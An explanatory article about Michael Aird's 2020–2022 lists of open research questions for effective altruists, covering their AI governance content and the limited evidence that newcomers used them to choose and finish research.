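# Michael Aird's lists of open research questions in AI governance and strategy

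## Who made these lists, when, and why?

Between 2020 and 2022, the researcher Michael Aird compiled long lists of research questions for other people to take up. He posted most of them, under the name MichaelA, on the EA Forum, a discussion site that the Centre for Effective Altruism builds and moderates. The best known is *A central directory for open research questions* (2020) ("the directory"), a list of lists, most of them by other people. *Crucial questions for longtermists* (2020) ("Crucial Questions") is Aird's tree of broad questions about how to improve the long-run future. *Politics, Policy, and Security from a Broad Longtermist Perspective* (2021) ("the 2021 agenda") is a draft he wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. AI governance, the study and practice of the rules, institutions and policies that shape how people build and use AI, is one of many subjects in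 these lists, along with pandemics, nuclear war, animal welfare and moral philosophy.

The lists came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and try to act on the answer. The name dates from 2012. According to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, people from that organisation and from the careers advice group 80,000 Hours coined it when they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism.

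Some of the movement's members are longtermists. MacAskill (2019), in *'Longtermism'*, informally defines longtermism as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists pay particular attention to existential risks. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of these, which covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Lists about existential risk include questions about dictatorship and world government because a global tyranny that never ended would meet the second part of this definition, even if humanity survived.

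The term "strategy research" comes from the group Aird was working for when he made the first lists. In *A case for strategy research*, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson define it as high-level research on how best to achieve a high-level goal. They place it between research on values (what should we care about?) and research on tactics (how do we carry out the plan?). For example, how to divide resources among existential risks is a strategic question, while how to foster trust between the US and Chinese governments on AI development is a tactical one. They acknowledge that the boundary is gradual. They use "AI strategy" to mean strategy research on existential risk from AI, which is close enough to AI governance that the directory lists the two under one heading.

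### Aird's career and the order of the lists

Aird had published a psychology paper and taught at a high school before he joined Convergence Analysis as a researcher and writer. In a self-introduction from that time, he warned readers that he was "pretty new to the area". Convergence was then a research collaboration on existential risk strategy between David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain. Kristoffersson and Cheng (2024) date that phase to 2017–2021 in *Announcing Convergence Analysis*. The organisation has since relaunched as an institute for research on AI scenarios and governance.

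The MichaelA profile on the Forum also lists a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose research agenda concerns conflict and cooperation involving advanced AI, and a research scholar position at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By October 2021 Aird was a staff researcher at Rethink Priorities, which works on animal welfare, global health and longtermist topics. Rethink Priorities' *Senior Research Manager Michael Aird on Hear This Idea* gives his background as political and cognitive psychology and teaching. AI governance became his main work only later, when he co-led Rethink Priorities' team on it. He then co-directed the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) until November 2023, before becoming an adviser there and a fellow at RAND, according to IAPS's *Michael Aird*.

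The lists fall into this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 April 2020 | Aird posts the directory |
| 29 July 2020 | Aird posts Crucial Questions |
| 3 October 2021 | Last dated update of the 2021 agenda |
| 8 April 2022 | Aird posts a set of nuclear risk research ideas |
| December 2022 | Last update of the directory |

The two best-known lists date from 2020, when Aird was at Convergence. They are easy to misdate to 2021–2022 because by then he was at Rethink Priorities, writing new agendas and still adding to the directory. Aird wrote Crucial Questions for Convergence, drawing on earlier writings by Shovelain and Kristoffersson, but he described the directory only as "related to" his work there.

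Aird probably made his final additions to the directory in the last days of 2022. Its AI section includes a set of questions by Ben Cottier on how AI technology spreads, which was posted on 21 December 2022 according to *Research agendas, questions, and project lists*, the Forum's index of such posts.

### Questions scattered over many posts

People wanted a single list before Aird became involved. In February 2019 Aaron Gertler, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked Forum users for help in *What are some lists of open questions in effective altruism?* (2019). He knew of four resources: a list of project ideas, a funder's questions about its own grantmaking, one research group's open questions, and a series of posts on AI alignment by Paul Christiano that discussed open questions but did not quite list them. Gertler wanted questions that research or experiment could settle, such as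 what makes people return to a donation website. He excluded questions like whether someone could build an Amazon for charitable donations, because the answer depends on competitive execution.

People replied with more sources, including a thesis-topic site, an academic institute's agenda and Jacy Reese's list of "half-baked" research ideas for volunteers. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had meant to contribute several lists but found that others had already posted them all. One user, Habryka, then said he would be excited to see someone collate everything into one large post, because having to click through so many links was a trivial inconvenience that still significantly discouraged him from reading them.

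Gertler answered that the Centre hoped eventually to give the Forum an "Open Questions" page that would be the most comprehensive source of its kind. Commenters would be able to attach relevant papers to a question and summarise the progress made. He promised no date and did not know what form the page would take. Another user welcomed the idea because it would help newcomers catch up on existing discussions. Aird included this thread in the directory he posted fourteen months later, noting that he thought he had already taken everything relevant from it.

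### The case for making collections

Aird made a general argument for this sort of writing between the thread and the directory, in *Suggestion: EAs should post more summaries and collections*, published on 9 March 2020. It starts by observing that effective altruism and its neighbouring communities were young and had not consolidated what they knew. People discussed useful ideas mostly in person, or in fragments across several sites. They used a term without defining it, gave it several meanings, or coined three terms for much the same thing. As a result, newcomers struggled to build on earlier work, and some reinvented it.

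Aird proposed two remedies, summaries and collections. A summary is an accessible account of a topic whose existing literature is long, academic or assumes prior knowledge. Summaries take time and can be hard to write, so he put more emphasis on collections, which are bare lists of quotations, sources, definitions or terms and which he thought could take little extra effort. For example, while drafting a post he realised that he was unsure what "global catastrophic risk" meant, looked it up, found several competing definitions and posted them all. He also gathered every quotation he could find on the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would secure its survival and then think carefully about its values before taking irreversible steps. He also wanted that collection to show how little had been written on the idea, which might persuade readers that they had a decent chance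 of saying something new.

Most of these early collections appeared as comments on *MichaelA's Quick takes* (2019), his running page of short notes. He estimated that each had taken him little or almost no time, since he was doing the reading anyway. Lists of research questions appear in the March post only as something others had already usefully collected.

He also suggested that collecting questions might be a small version of "Task Y", effective altruism's label for a kind of work the movement was looking for. Such work is useful, doesn't require building a career around effective altruism, stays effective as more people join in, and has a benefit that is clear to the person doing it. Collecting fits the career condition well, but it is doubtful that it stays effective as more people do it. Aird opened the directory by observing that EA had seen a proliferation of research questions and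 now "even a proliferation of collections" of them. Each new collection gathers some scattered material but is also one more thing to find, so past a certain number of collections, the material is scattered again.

Saulius, a commenter on the March post, had made roughly this point. He thought such material would be better in one place, such as an expanded version of EA Concepts (a site of short entries on the movement's vocabulary), a wiki already in preparation, or posts listing the existing collections. Aird agreed on 26 March that "some central directory" would be ideal, though he meant for summaries and collections in general. Less than four weeks later, he published a directory for research questions.

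Jamie Harris liked the idea and wanted to extend it to short literature reviews, reasoning that people often spend 10 to 40 hours reading up on a sub-topic for their own decisions and could publish their notes with little more effort. But he raised a different concern, that notes laid out as a literature review can look more confident than their author is, even with caveats, and can draw criticism for low rigour. This concern applies less to lists of questions than to reviews and summaries, which make claims. The comparable risk with a list is that readers take a question's inclusion as a sign that someone has judged it important.

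Aird wondered whether lists of sources were worth making, since academic papers already have reference lists. He thought they were, because reference lists include much that is irrelevant and tend to leave out blog posts and podcasts, which may be the best material on neglected topics. He was less sure whether a few well-built databases would serve readers better than many quick lists. In a later edit he reported more confidence in collecting sources and cited the upvotes his collections had received as weak evidence. The evidence is weak because an upvote shows only that a reader was glad the list existed, not whether anyone built on it. By July 2020 the Forum had a tagging system that did part of the same job, but tags could only gather posts on the Forum itself, and many of the agendas Aird wanted to list were on organisations' own websites.

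### What each list was for

Aird meant the directory to help people find questions to investigate, and he expected it to grow into something more ambitious. The original post had a section, which he removed in March 2022, on what the directory could become with readers' help. Someone could pull the individual questions out of all the linked documents and sort them by topic. Each question could then come with suggestions on how to approach it, sub-questions, links to half-finished drafts, tags for the skills it required, and even cash prizes for a good answer. He did not expect to have time for any of this himself, so he put up a Google Doc that anyone could comment on and offered to hand over control of it. Readers sent in missing lists, and he was still adding their suggestions in September 2021.

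Before posting, Aird emailed Gertler to ask how valuable such a resource would be. In his reply, quoted in the same section, Gertler said he was not sure how often people looked at lists of open questions when choosing what to research. He still thought such a document should exist, because people had asked him for one and it would be good to have somewhere to send them. He wrote that a comprehensive, regularly updated version might merit a grant, but its maker would first have to argue that at least a few people who would otherwise have picked poor topics would use it.

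Crucial Questions addressed a related but broader problem. Existential risk reduction had attracted money, talent, attention and research over the previous decade, but Aird found that the research was scattered across articles, blogs, books, podcasts and videos that often used different terms for similar things. Readers could also seldom tell how an argument related to the larger choice of what to work on. Because a directory of links would not show this, Crucial Questions breaks large strategic questions into the smaller ones that inform them, and links to notes and sources on each group. Aird wanted it to serve as an aid to thought, a kind of research agenda and a structured reading list.

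This was close to what Convergence believed the field needed. Rozendal and colleagues had argued that research in a new field starts slowly because its problems are messy and entangled, speeds up once people have separated them and identified the central questions, and slows again when the remaining questions are intractable or belong to a lower level. They placed existential risk reduction near the start of this S-shaped curve and thought mistakes there were harmful. For example, approaching the wrong policymakers, or approaching them badly, could make governments take the risks less seriously. On that view, sorting questions is a contribution even before anyone answers them. However, the argument comes from an organisation explaining why it had been founded to do strategy research, and the curve is a proposed model with no data behind it.

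Aird wrote the 2021 agenda for a more practical purpose, as a plan that Rethink Priorities' longtermist team might follow from 2022, probably under his leadership. He labelled it an early draft that represented only his own views. This time he complained that the area was neglected, as he knew of no organisation with more than a couple of researchers who were motivated by longtermism and worked across politics, conflict and institutions rather than in a single field. He said the Centre for the Governance of AI came close but concentrated on AI. Because the draft contained far more questions than Rethink Priorities could tackle, Aird invited outside researchers to take some of them. He also hoped that funders who read it would pay for the work to start sooner.

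## What do the lists ask about AI governance?

Of the three documents, only the directory has a part on AI governance. Most of the relevant questions in Crucial Questions and the more detailed 2021 agenda are under other headings, such as war, dictatorship and international institutions.

### The directory

Aird sorted the directory by cause, the effective altruist term for a problem area such as global health or animal welfare. It has more than 80 entries, most of them one line with a linked title, an author and a year. About thirty concern AI, and only one, from 2014, covers global health and development. In 2021 a reader called this gap noticeable, since most individual giving in the movement went to that area.

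Aird also included documents that weren't written as collections of questions, as long as readers could very easily infer questions from them, for example from the problems an author had identified. In September 2021, a reader named Vael Gates suggested two more posts for the AI part, but warned that one contained only three research questions and wasn't really about generating them. Aird added only the other one.

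Aird advised readers to consider picking one set of questions that suited their skills, interests or plans and ignoring the rest. This is sensible advice for a directory with more than 80 entries, but the directory gives readers little help in choosing. It does not rank the lists or their questions, and it does not record which questions people have answered, though it includes a general warning that some may no longer be "open". Aird had not vetted everything, and noted that he had not checked most of the material by Paul Christiano that he linked to. The directory also does almost nothing to connect readers with mentors, apart from noting that Effective Thesis, which helps students choose thesis topics, offers discussion and coaching.

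The part on AI policy, strategy and governance has 19 main entries, compared with ten named lists and a bundle of Christiano's writings in the part on technical safety. Seventeen carry dates, from 2014 to 2022. They fall into a few kinds:

- **Organisations' agendas (six entries).** Two are from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The others are from the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group AI Impacts, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington.
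- **Lists for people trained in another field (six).** Two are for economists, one of them by Aird himself (*Problems in AI risk that economists could potentially contribute to*, 2021). There is one each for social scientists, philosophers, and psychologists and cognitive scientists, and one for anybody outside AI.
- **Forecasting and the spread of technology (three).** Two deal with predicting AI progress, and one is Ben Cottier's set of questions on how AI technology diffuses.
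- **Cooperation (one).** This is *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Allan Dafoe and colleagues. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda covers similar ground.
- **Others (three).** These are project suggestions from a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, a post by Tom Sittler on how the arguments for AI risk had shifted, and Luke Muehlhauser's 2014 list of studies on superintelligence.

Several of these lists have little to do with governance. The heading apparently still began with "Less technical" when Gates wrote in, and that describes the contents better. In *Technical AGI safety research outside AI*, Ngo (2019) asks which norms and institutions AI safety researchers should import from other disciplines, and what those researchers disagree about most. These questions are about a research community, and no government or company would need the answers to regulate AI. Ngo's list also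 ends with pointers to lists by Muehlhauser, AI Impacts, Wei Dai and Kaj Sotala, who all have their own entries in the same part of the directory, so the 19 entries are less independent than they look.

The lists also vary in quality. Risto Uuk wrote the other list for economists purely for his own use, and Aird passes on the warning that nobody should read it as a set of confident recommendations. Anyone who takes Aird's advice and reads only the governance part will miss four relevant lists. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 questions are under a separate heading for mixed technical and non-technical work, and the Legal Priorities Project's agenda, Crucial Questions and the 2021 agenda are under longtermism.

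### Crucial Questions

The title comes from the term "crucial consideration", which Aird defines as a consideration likely to cause a major shift in our view of interventions or areas. A crucial question is one whose answer might be such a consideration. One example from the AI branch is whether anyone will know in advance that transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution) is coming soon. Donors have a reason to save their money until then if they expect several years of clear warning, and to spend it now if they expect none.

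A question could qualify in any of three ways:

1. Longtermists disagree about the answer, and their beliefs about it play an explicit role in their strategies.
2. Some longtermists think that learning more about it would change their strategy.
3. Some longtermists seem not to have noticed the question at all, and noticing it might change what they do.

Aird left out questions on which practically all longtermists agree. He related the rest to the idea of a "double crux", a point two people disagree about, where either would change their conclusion if they turned out to be wrong about that point. The first two tests depend on what longtermists actually believe. Aird had no systematic data on this and said that collecting some was a possible next step. The third test is easy to pass, because almost any neglected question might influence someone who came across it.

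Crucial Questions also assumes longtermism, mostly leaves out moral philosophy, and stops at a certain level of detail. For example, Aird asks how likely attackers in a nuclear war are to target military forces rather than cities, but not which cities they would hit. He acknowledged that the cut-off for detail was somewhat arbitrary.

The questions form a tree. Each topic has top-level questions, and those have sub-questions that help answer them. Most topics are phrased as the value of, and best approaches to, some kind of work. To judge the best time to donate, for example, a longtermist would want to know how much influence over the future people will have at different dates. That depends partly on whether the causes longtermists care about will become less neglected.

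The AI branch has six top-level questions, which Aird's draft sets out most legibly:

| Top-level question | What the sub-questions cover |
|---|---|
| Can people build artificial general intelligence or transformative AI, and are they likely to? | None |
| What form will it take? | None, but Aird contrasts single agents with a collection of specialised AI services |
| What will the timeline be? | Difficulty, effort, sudden jumps, the role of individual insights, advance warning, past trends |
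| How much should longtermists prioritise AI? | Size of the risk, difficulty of safety, whether others will handle it, suffering, other long-term effects |
| What forms might a catastrophe take? | None |
| What are the best ways to reduce risks or increase benefits? | Value of near-term work, possible harms of safety work, importance of governance |

Most of the branch consists of sub-questions on timelines and priorities, some of which concern governance indirectly. Aird asks whether people will deal adequately with AI safety and governance if longtermists do nothing, and splits this into two questions. The first is whether developers will solve safety problems anyway because safer systems are more capable or useful. The second is whether, if AI is dangerous, clearer evidence of the danger will appear and lead people to behave better. A confident yes to both would weaken the case for longtermists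 to work on AI governance.

Governance work itself gets one line out of 28, the last in the branch. Aird asks how important AI governance, strategy and policy work is, and which types matter most and why, but lists no sub-questions. This probably reflects his chosen level of detail more than a low opinion of the field, since he doesn't break technical safety down into research problems either. He considered such breakdowns a matter of tactics, or of strategy within a narrower domain, and left them to the sources he linked to. A reader could use the tree to think about whether to go into AI governance, but would have to look elsewhere for something to work on.

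The questions on totalitarianism and dystopias are closer to actual policy. Aird asks whether further development of surveillance technology, or the use of AI by police or armies, would make a lasting global dictatorship more likely. In each case he also asks whether the same change would reduce other risks, so a researcher who finds a danger still has to weigh it against a possible benefit.

Aird kept a separate document for subjects he was unsure how to treat. He wrote there that lethal autonomous weapons did not strike him as "super important" and that the AI section probably covered what mattered about them, though he was not certain. He gave them more space in the 2021 agenda. Government power, centralisation and surveillance already came up under the topic of totalitarianism, but he considered them very important and wondered whether they needed their own topic, which would also cover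 how they might reduce other risks. He thought of them less as risks in themselves than as things that make other risks larger or smaller.

### The 2021 agenda

Aird divided the agenda into six topics:

- war and military technology
- relations and cooperation between countries
- better institutions and policies
- the protection and spread of democracy
- authoritarian rule and dystopias
- China, as a source of both risks and opportunities

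He grouped the six topics mainly because the same knowledge of history, political science and international relations is useful for all of them, as are many of the same contacts. Conclusions on one topic also affect the others. For instance, if a permanent global dictatorship is a serious danger, it is less obvious that longtermists should support closer global cooperation.

AI was deliberately left out of the six. Aird borrowed a distinction from Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours between targeted and broad longtermism. Targeted longtermists mostly work on a few specific dangers, such as AI or engineered pandemics. Broad longtermists try to improve important decisions in general over the coming decades, because they are unsure which ones will matter most. They therefore study "risk factors" such as war and economic stagnation, which make a catastrophe more likely without directly causing one.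 Aird thought that longtermists as a group were giving the targeted approach substantially more weight, and that the right balance was very hard to determine. He concluded that people should choose between the approaches mainly by which was neglected and which suited them. This argument supports having somebody do the broad work, but it doesn't help that person choose among the many questions in the agenda.

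The most direct question about AI comes under military technology, where Aird asks whether "AI arms control" is a useful idea and which such efforts are worth pursuing. The questions near it are about arms control in general. Should advocates seek new treaties, amend old ones, or improve how governments carry them out? How much did academic research, non-profit campaigning and diplomacy each contribute to past agreements? How much influence can a treaty have if nobody can verify compliance? Verification matters especially for AI, since a government can copy or conceal software far more easily than a missile.

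Aird gives autonomous weapons their own heading. He asks whether they increase existential risk and, if so, how. He also asks whether a treaty restricting them would be beneficial, and whether the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants such a treaty, has been a good use of resources. Elsewhere he raises the possibility of a taboo against these weapons, like the one that some scholars believe has discouraged the use of nuclear weapons.

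On China, he asks who influences policy on AI and other technologies, how this has changed under Xi Jinping, and how the government, elites and public view potentially dangerous technologies. This is one of the few places where he suggests how to begin. A researcher could look at policy documents, the regulation of technology companies, funding levels, and documentaries on state-controlled television.

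The questions about global institutions start with world government. Aird asks which forms of it, or steps towards it, are most likely, and how much its initial form would determine what it later became. He also asks whether opportunities to create such institutions arise mainly after major wars, as with the League of Nations and the United Nations. If they do, preparing for the next opportunity might be better than campaigning now. He wants researchers to ask the same questions about international institutions more broadly, which would include any future agency for AI.

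Most topics also include a question about the "best actions" to take, and Aird wrote one set of sub-questions to use each time:

- Which organisations already work on the problem, how effective are they, and what could they do with more money, staff or advice? When would giving them more do harm?
- Which actions have worked in the past, why, and would they work now?
- Which actions are the most cost-effective?
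- Which achieve the most per talented person?
- Which are longtermists better placed than others to take?
- Which popular proposals are inefficient or counterproductive?

These are mostly the questions a funder would ask, which fits Aird's expectation that the research would perhaps mainly influence funding decisions. They suit a problem people have worked on for decades, like nuclear arms control, better than a new one. In 2021 there was little past action on advanced AI to evaluate, so a researcher would have had to reason from other technologies.

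Aird listed six arguments against pursuing the agenda. Many of the questions may have little bearing on the decisions that matter most for the long-term future. The questions may be too hard to answer, and the people best placed to act on an answer, such as the US government or Chinese elites, may be hard to influence. Other researchers may already have studied the questions. Rethink Priorities' researchers may lack the right skills and connections. Even if none of this is true, their time may be better used on another subject. Some of the findings could also be dangerous to publish.

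He replied briefly that he thought Rethink Priorities should give the agenda some staff time anyway, partly because its researchers could keep these arguments in mind while planning and doing the work. This is a reasonable answer to the worries about relevance, difficulty and dangerous findings, since a careful researcher can drop a bad question or withhold a result. He said more about skills elsewhere in the document, where he pointed to colleagues with doctorates in political science and security studies and to one proficient in Mandarin. But careful planning within the agenda can't show that the agenda is a better use of time than something outside it. Showing that would require comparing it with particular alternatives, which the draft doesn't do.

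### From a broad question to a research project

The possibility of permanent authoritarian rule appears in both documents, so it shows how far each takes a researcher. In Crucial Questions, Aird starts by asking how high the existential risk from totalitarianism and dystopias is. He divides this into how likely such a regime is to arise and take over the world, and how likely it is to last long enough to amount to an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives the risk:

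P(catastrophe) = P(regime arises) × P(regime lasts, given that it arises)

If either probability is very low, so is the risk. Studies of coups, conquests and failing democracies are relevant to the first probability, and studies of how dictatorships end are relevant to the second.

Political scientists usually treat totalitarianism as an extreme kind of authoritarianism. In the 2021 agenda, Aird guessed that a stable totalitarian regime would be worse than other stable authoritarian regimes but less likely to arise, so he widened the subject from totalitarianism to authoritarianism and asked which types longtermists should worry about. He also included a possibility missing from the formula, that an authoritarian government could make other catastrophes more likely, for example by starting wars, even if it never takes over the world.

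For each risk factor for stable totalitarianism that Caplan (2008) reviewed in *The totalitarian threat*, Aird asks how likely it is to occur and how much it would increase the danger. He asks what military and economic advantages authoritarian states have, and whether these depend on the size of the state. He also asks how different events would have to have been for Nazi Germany to win the Second World War, and how long its dominance might have lasted.

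He also asks whether each factor is good or bad overall. Mass surveillance and world government, for example, might make permanent dictatorship more likely but extinction less likely. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview that 80,000 Hours published three years later, in 2024, describes a similar conflict. It says the world may need global monitoring and enforcement to stop people misusing powerful technologies, but warns that totalitarians could capture the institutions that do this. It says a permanent totalitarian regime is not particularly likely but shouldn't be dismissed.

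A researcher who wants to study one part of this, the use of AI by police, would still have a lot to decide after reading both documents. "AI" could mean face recognition in the street or software that censors private messages, and these might affect a government's survival differently. The effect might also depend on the type of regime, since a ruling party can replace its leader more easily than a personal dictatorship can.

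The outcome is harder to measure because no government has lasted forever. The researcher needs a substitute, such as whether a regime survives for another ten years, and a reason to think it is evidence about much longer periods. Comparing governments that buy police AI with those that don't could also mislead, because the buyers may already expect unrest. The researcher could instead look for cities or provinces that adopted the technology at different times for reasons unrelated to expected unrest, if such cases exist and the data are available.

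It also matters who will use the answer. An official considering export controls on surveillance equipment needs to know about particular products and countries. A donor choosing between AI governance and pandemic prevention needs a rough estimate of the total risk, and a careful study of one country's police might hardly change that estimate. Aird called his list illustrative, wrote that he had not yet put the questions into precise form, and expected Rethink Priorities to often study much narrower versions, limited to a few technologies, countries or historical cases. Narrowing a question like this takes some knowledge of the existing research, the data and the people who might act on the result, and newcomers are the readers least likely to have that knowledge.

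## Did newcomers use the lists to choose and finish research?

On 14 December 2021, twenty months after posting the directory, Aird wrote in a comment under the post that he knew of nobody who had definitely used it to choose a research project and then finished that project. He found this "kinda surprising and sad". He still thought the directory was useful, but people had used it less than he would have guessed.

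That is a strict test, and it depends on what people happened to tell him. In the directory, Aird asked readers to report missing collections, not projects they had started. A student who found a thesis topic in one of the linked agendas had no particular reason to write to him, and would more likely have cited the agenda than the directory. But Aird was well placed to hear about successes, because by then he had spent a lot of time on calls helping aspiring researchers with things like choosing topics. If dozens of people had been finishing projects from the directory, he would probably have met some of them, though he could easily have missed a handful. He did not assess the AI governance entries separately.

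EdoArad had published a list of research projects for newcomers in 2019. The day after the directory went up, he commented that nobody had yet contacted him to take on a project from his list. He had also gone through it in person with people who were interested in joining the group EA Israel and wanted a research project, with "very limited success". This is one organiser's experience with one list, but the in-person meetings are more informative than the lack of messages. The people he met already wanted a project and had somebody to discuss the list with, so not knowing about the list can't fully explain the limited success.

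Aird replied that he had heard similar things a few times and no longer found them surprising, though he still didn't fully understand why. Gertler's doubt about how often people consult such lists is consistent with those accounts, but Gertler had no figures either.

### What readers told Aird in 2020

Aird collected some data on his writing as a whole. At the start of September 2020 he posted *Please take a survey on the quality/impact of things I've written*, inviting anyone who had read his work on the EA Forum or LessWrong, a related discussion site, to respond anonymously. Most of his earlier feedback had come from people who gave their names, and he suspected that it was too kind. He wanted less biased feedback to help him decide whether he should be doing research and, if so, what kind.

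Aird later summarised the first 21 responses. Nine people answered the question about how his writing had affected their beliefs. Most of the changes they described seemed fairly small, and the directory was among the writings they named. Five people answered the question about decisions or plans. One said that a different list, Aird's collection of history topics worth investigating, had influenced them somewhat. Another said that something he wrote had contributed meaningfully to a piece of work, which Aird considered quite valuable, but Aird didn't say which of his writings it was.

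Respondents found Aird's summaries and collections very useful, but some were unimpressed by his original research. He had expected a difference in this direction, though a smaller one, and became more confident that the collections were worth making. One reader questioned the comparison because most original research is meant for a much smaller audience than a summary, so fewer people will find it useful however good it is. A collection can also help people who never start a project, for instance by showing them what others are working on.

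Aird recognised that the sample was tiny and self-selected, and that people might have been sparing his feelings. The survey also came less than five months after the directory and about a month after Crucial Questions, too soon for most readers to have chosen a topic, done the research and written it up. It provides reasonable evidence that some readers liked the collections, but very little evidence about finished research.

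### Who did use the directory?

Peter Slattery, who was involved in a volunteer research group called READI, left the most enthusiastic comment in January 2022, about six weeks after Aird's self-review. He wrote that he occasionally returned to the directory when thinking about what to research next, and that he recommended it to others. He thought it might have helped bring about "a lot of good outcomes", but he didn't give an example. His comment shows that at least one person used the directory as Aird intended, but Slattery was already involved in research in April 2020, so he was hardly a newcomer.

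The best-documented users were people making their own lists. Aird knew of two lists that the directory had substantially influenced. One was Arden Koehler and Howie Lempel's list for 80,000 Hours of research questions organised by discipline. Somebody told Aird that this list was more or less based on the directory, or at least much easier to make because of it. The other was *Humanities Research Ideas for Longtermists* (2021), which Lizka Vaintrob wrote as a starter project during an internship at Rethink Priorities.

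Vaintrob's list grew out of the history topics Aird published in 2020. In *Some EA Forum posts I'd like to write*, one of his colleagues later proposed extending them to the humanities in general. Vaintrob took up the proposal, linked to the directory at the end of her list, and asked anyone who started one of the projects to say so in a comment. Aird then added her list to the directory. Her list may well suit a historian or a literature student better than the directory does. But it is a case of one list leading to another, and Aird said in his self-review that he had seen no clear signs of impact from either her list or the 80,000 Hours one.

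Aird seems to have thought that newcomers needed a more selective list than the directory. In his notes for people who wanted to find out whether longtermist research suited them, he linked to the directory but gave more prominence to the 80,000 Hours list, because its makers had selected the questions, sorted them by discipline and tried to represent many areas. He also highlighted Crucial Questions as an overview of longtermism, but admitted he was probably somewhat biased in favour of his own work.

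The directory may have reached more students through the thesis-advice service Effective Thesis. In September 2020 a reader, Prabhat Soni, commented that Effective Thesis's page of research agendas probably had more visitors than Aird's post. He suggested putting the lists there and making it easy for anyone to propose additions. Aird passed this on through the organisation's website, and three days after Soni's comment he reported that Effective Thesis had basically done both.

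Several AI governance documents from the directory now appear on that page, Effective Thesis' *Explore research agendas related to the topics we recommend*. They include the Center for a New American Security's agenda, Muehlhauser's questions on superintelligence and a 2021 collection of ideas from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The last came out after Soni's suggestion, so Effective Thesis kept adding to the page. The page is the most likely route for unseen use in AI governance, because a student could have found a topic there, perhaps with coaching from Effective Thesis, without hearing of Aird.

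### Four pieces of research by interns

At first sight, the 2021 agenda has a better record. A reader hoped to talk to Aird about how he had prioritised among its many questions. Aird replied that he had done no further work on the agenda since sharing it, but that interns at Rethink Priorities had produced some related work, and he linked to four posts.

The first, *Towards a longtermist framework for evaluating democracy-related interventions* (Barnes and Buhl, 2021), divides liberal democracy into seven features, such as competitive elections, individual rights and voter competence, and considers how each might affect seven goals, including preventing war between great powers. Barnes and Buhl tentatively conclude that voter competence should be as high as possible, and that the other six features should be fairly high but short of the maximum. This was their first research project in effective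 altruism, and they had about three weeks for it. They did not thoroughly assess how important, neglected or tractable work on any of the features would be, so a funder would still need answers to most of Aird's questions about the best actions to take.

In the second post, *Key characteristics for evaluating future global governance institutions*, Gil (2021) proposes judging world governments and other powerful global institutions by their benevolence, competence, power, stability and scope. For example, it may be bad to give a benevolent world government better surveillance technology if its values could easily change under the next leader. Gil leaves it to future research to determine which kinds of world government are most likely, a question Aird also asks in the agenda.

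Vaintrob wrote the other two. In one, she tries to work out what effective altruists mean by "improving institutional decision-making", and whether it is good to make an institution more effective when its goals are bad. The other, *Issues with Futarchy*, argues that the movement should not spend resources promoting futarchy, a proposed system of government in which people vote on goals and betting markets determine which policies to adopt. Among other problems, she says, rich people would have more influence over the markets than poor people, and any official measure of welfare could be manipulated. This is the sort of answer Aird wanted when he asked which popular proposals were inefficient or counterproductive.

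So newcomers did finish research on subjects in the agenda, though none of the four posts is mainly about AI governance. It is much less clear that they got their topics from the agenda. The interns don't mention it in their acknowledgements, and where they explain how a project began, they give other origins:

| Post | Origin or main influence | Help from staff |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | A conversation between Aird and three colleagues | Extensive notes; many long comments from Aird |
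| Global institutions | An attempt to evaluate possible world governments, using a 2020 framework by Aird and Shovelain | Feedback from Aird and others |
| Institutional decision-making | Vaintrob's confusion about the subject while finishing a project on prediction markets | Feedback from Aird and others |
| Futarchy | Other people's enthusiasm for the idea | Supervision by Linch Zhang; conversations with Aird |

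Barnes and Buhl published on 28 July 2021, more than two months before the last dated update of Aird's agenda. This is also evidence that the interns didn't simply choose from an agenda Aird had already written. Barnes and Buhl may have seen an earlier draft, or Aird may have used the same ideas in the agenda and in his conversations with colleagues. Either way, Aird clearly influenced the four posts, mostly through notes, comments and conversation.

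Even if the interns did consult the agenda, it would be hard to say how much it helped. They also had a supervisor, colleagues to review drafts, a fixed period for the work and an organisation to publish it, and Rethink Priorities had chosen them from a large pool of applicants. Any of these could explain why they finished. Nobody compared them with similar people who had a supervisor but no list, or a list but no supervisor, which would help separate the effects.

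### Why were lists not enough?

EdoArad offered an explanation in the same exchange with Aird in April 2020. He thought that making a noticeable contribution to research is difficult, that even a small step can be intimidating and slow, and that it is hard to work alone on somebody else's problem. Most people have their own interests and ideas about what is important, and he thought it unclear to them why they should focus on "subquestion 3.5.1". He suggested three motives that might make up for this: recognition for good work, skills or credentials that help a career, and the company of other people.

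A list by itself provides none of these, so on this account a longer or better-organised list wouldn't help much. But just having people to work with may not be enough either. EdoArad had tried to start a local group to do research for ALLFED, an organisation that works on feeding people after a global catastrophe, but it didn't work out. He wondered about inviting people around the world to collaborate on one small problem that an organisation wanted solved, perhaps for a prize.

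Aird first guessed that pay and an organisation would help most people and be necessary for many, but that some curious people with free time could manage without them. He returned to the problem in May 2021 with a series of posts, beginning with *Improving the EA-aligned research pipeline* (2021). He wrote that there were plenty of people who wanted to do research, plenty of questions, and funders willing to pay for good answers. This sometimes led to good research, but more slowly than he wanted, and many of the people, questions and funds went unused. Experienced people had to spend a lot of time on coaching and hiring, and some aspiring researchers still chose unimportant questions or handled good ones badly.

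He gave the example of Rethink Priorities, which had recently received about 665 applications for about 10 summer internships. It had turned down some people it would have been happy to take if it had somewhat more money and management capacity. EdoArad, by contrast, had received no enquiries about his list. This is not a controlled comparison, because an internship at a known organisation differs from a list of projects in many ways, including publicity. Still, it suggests that many newcomers wanted to do research and were looking for a position rather than a list of projects.

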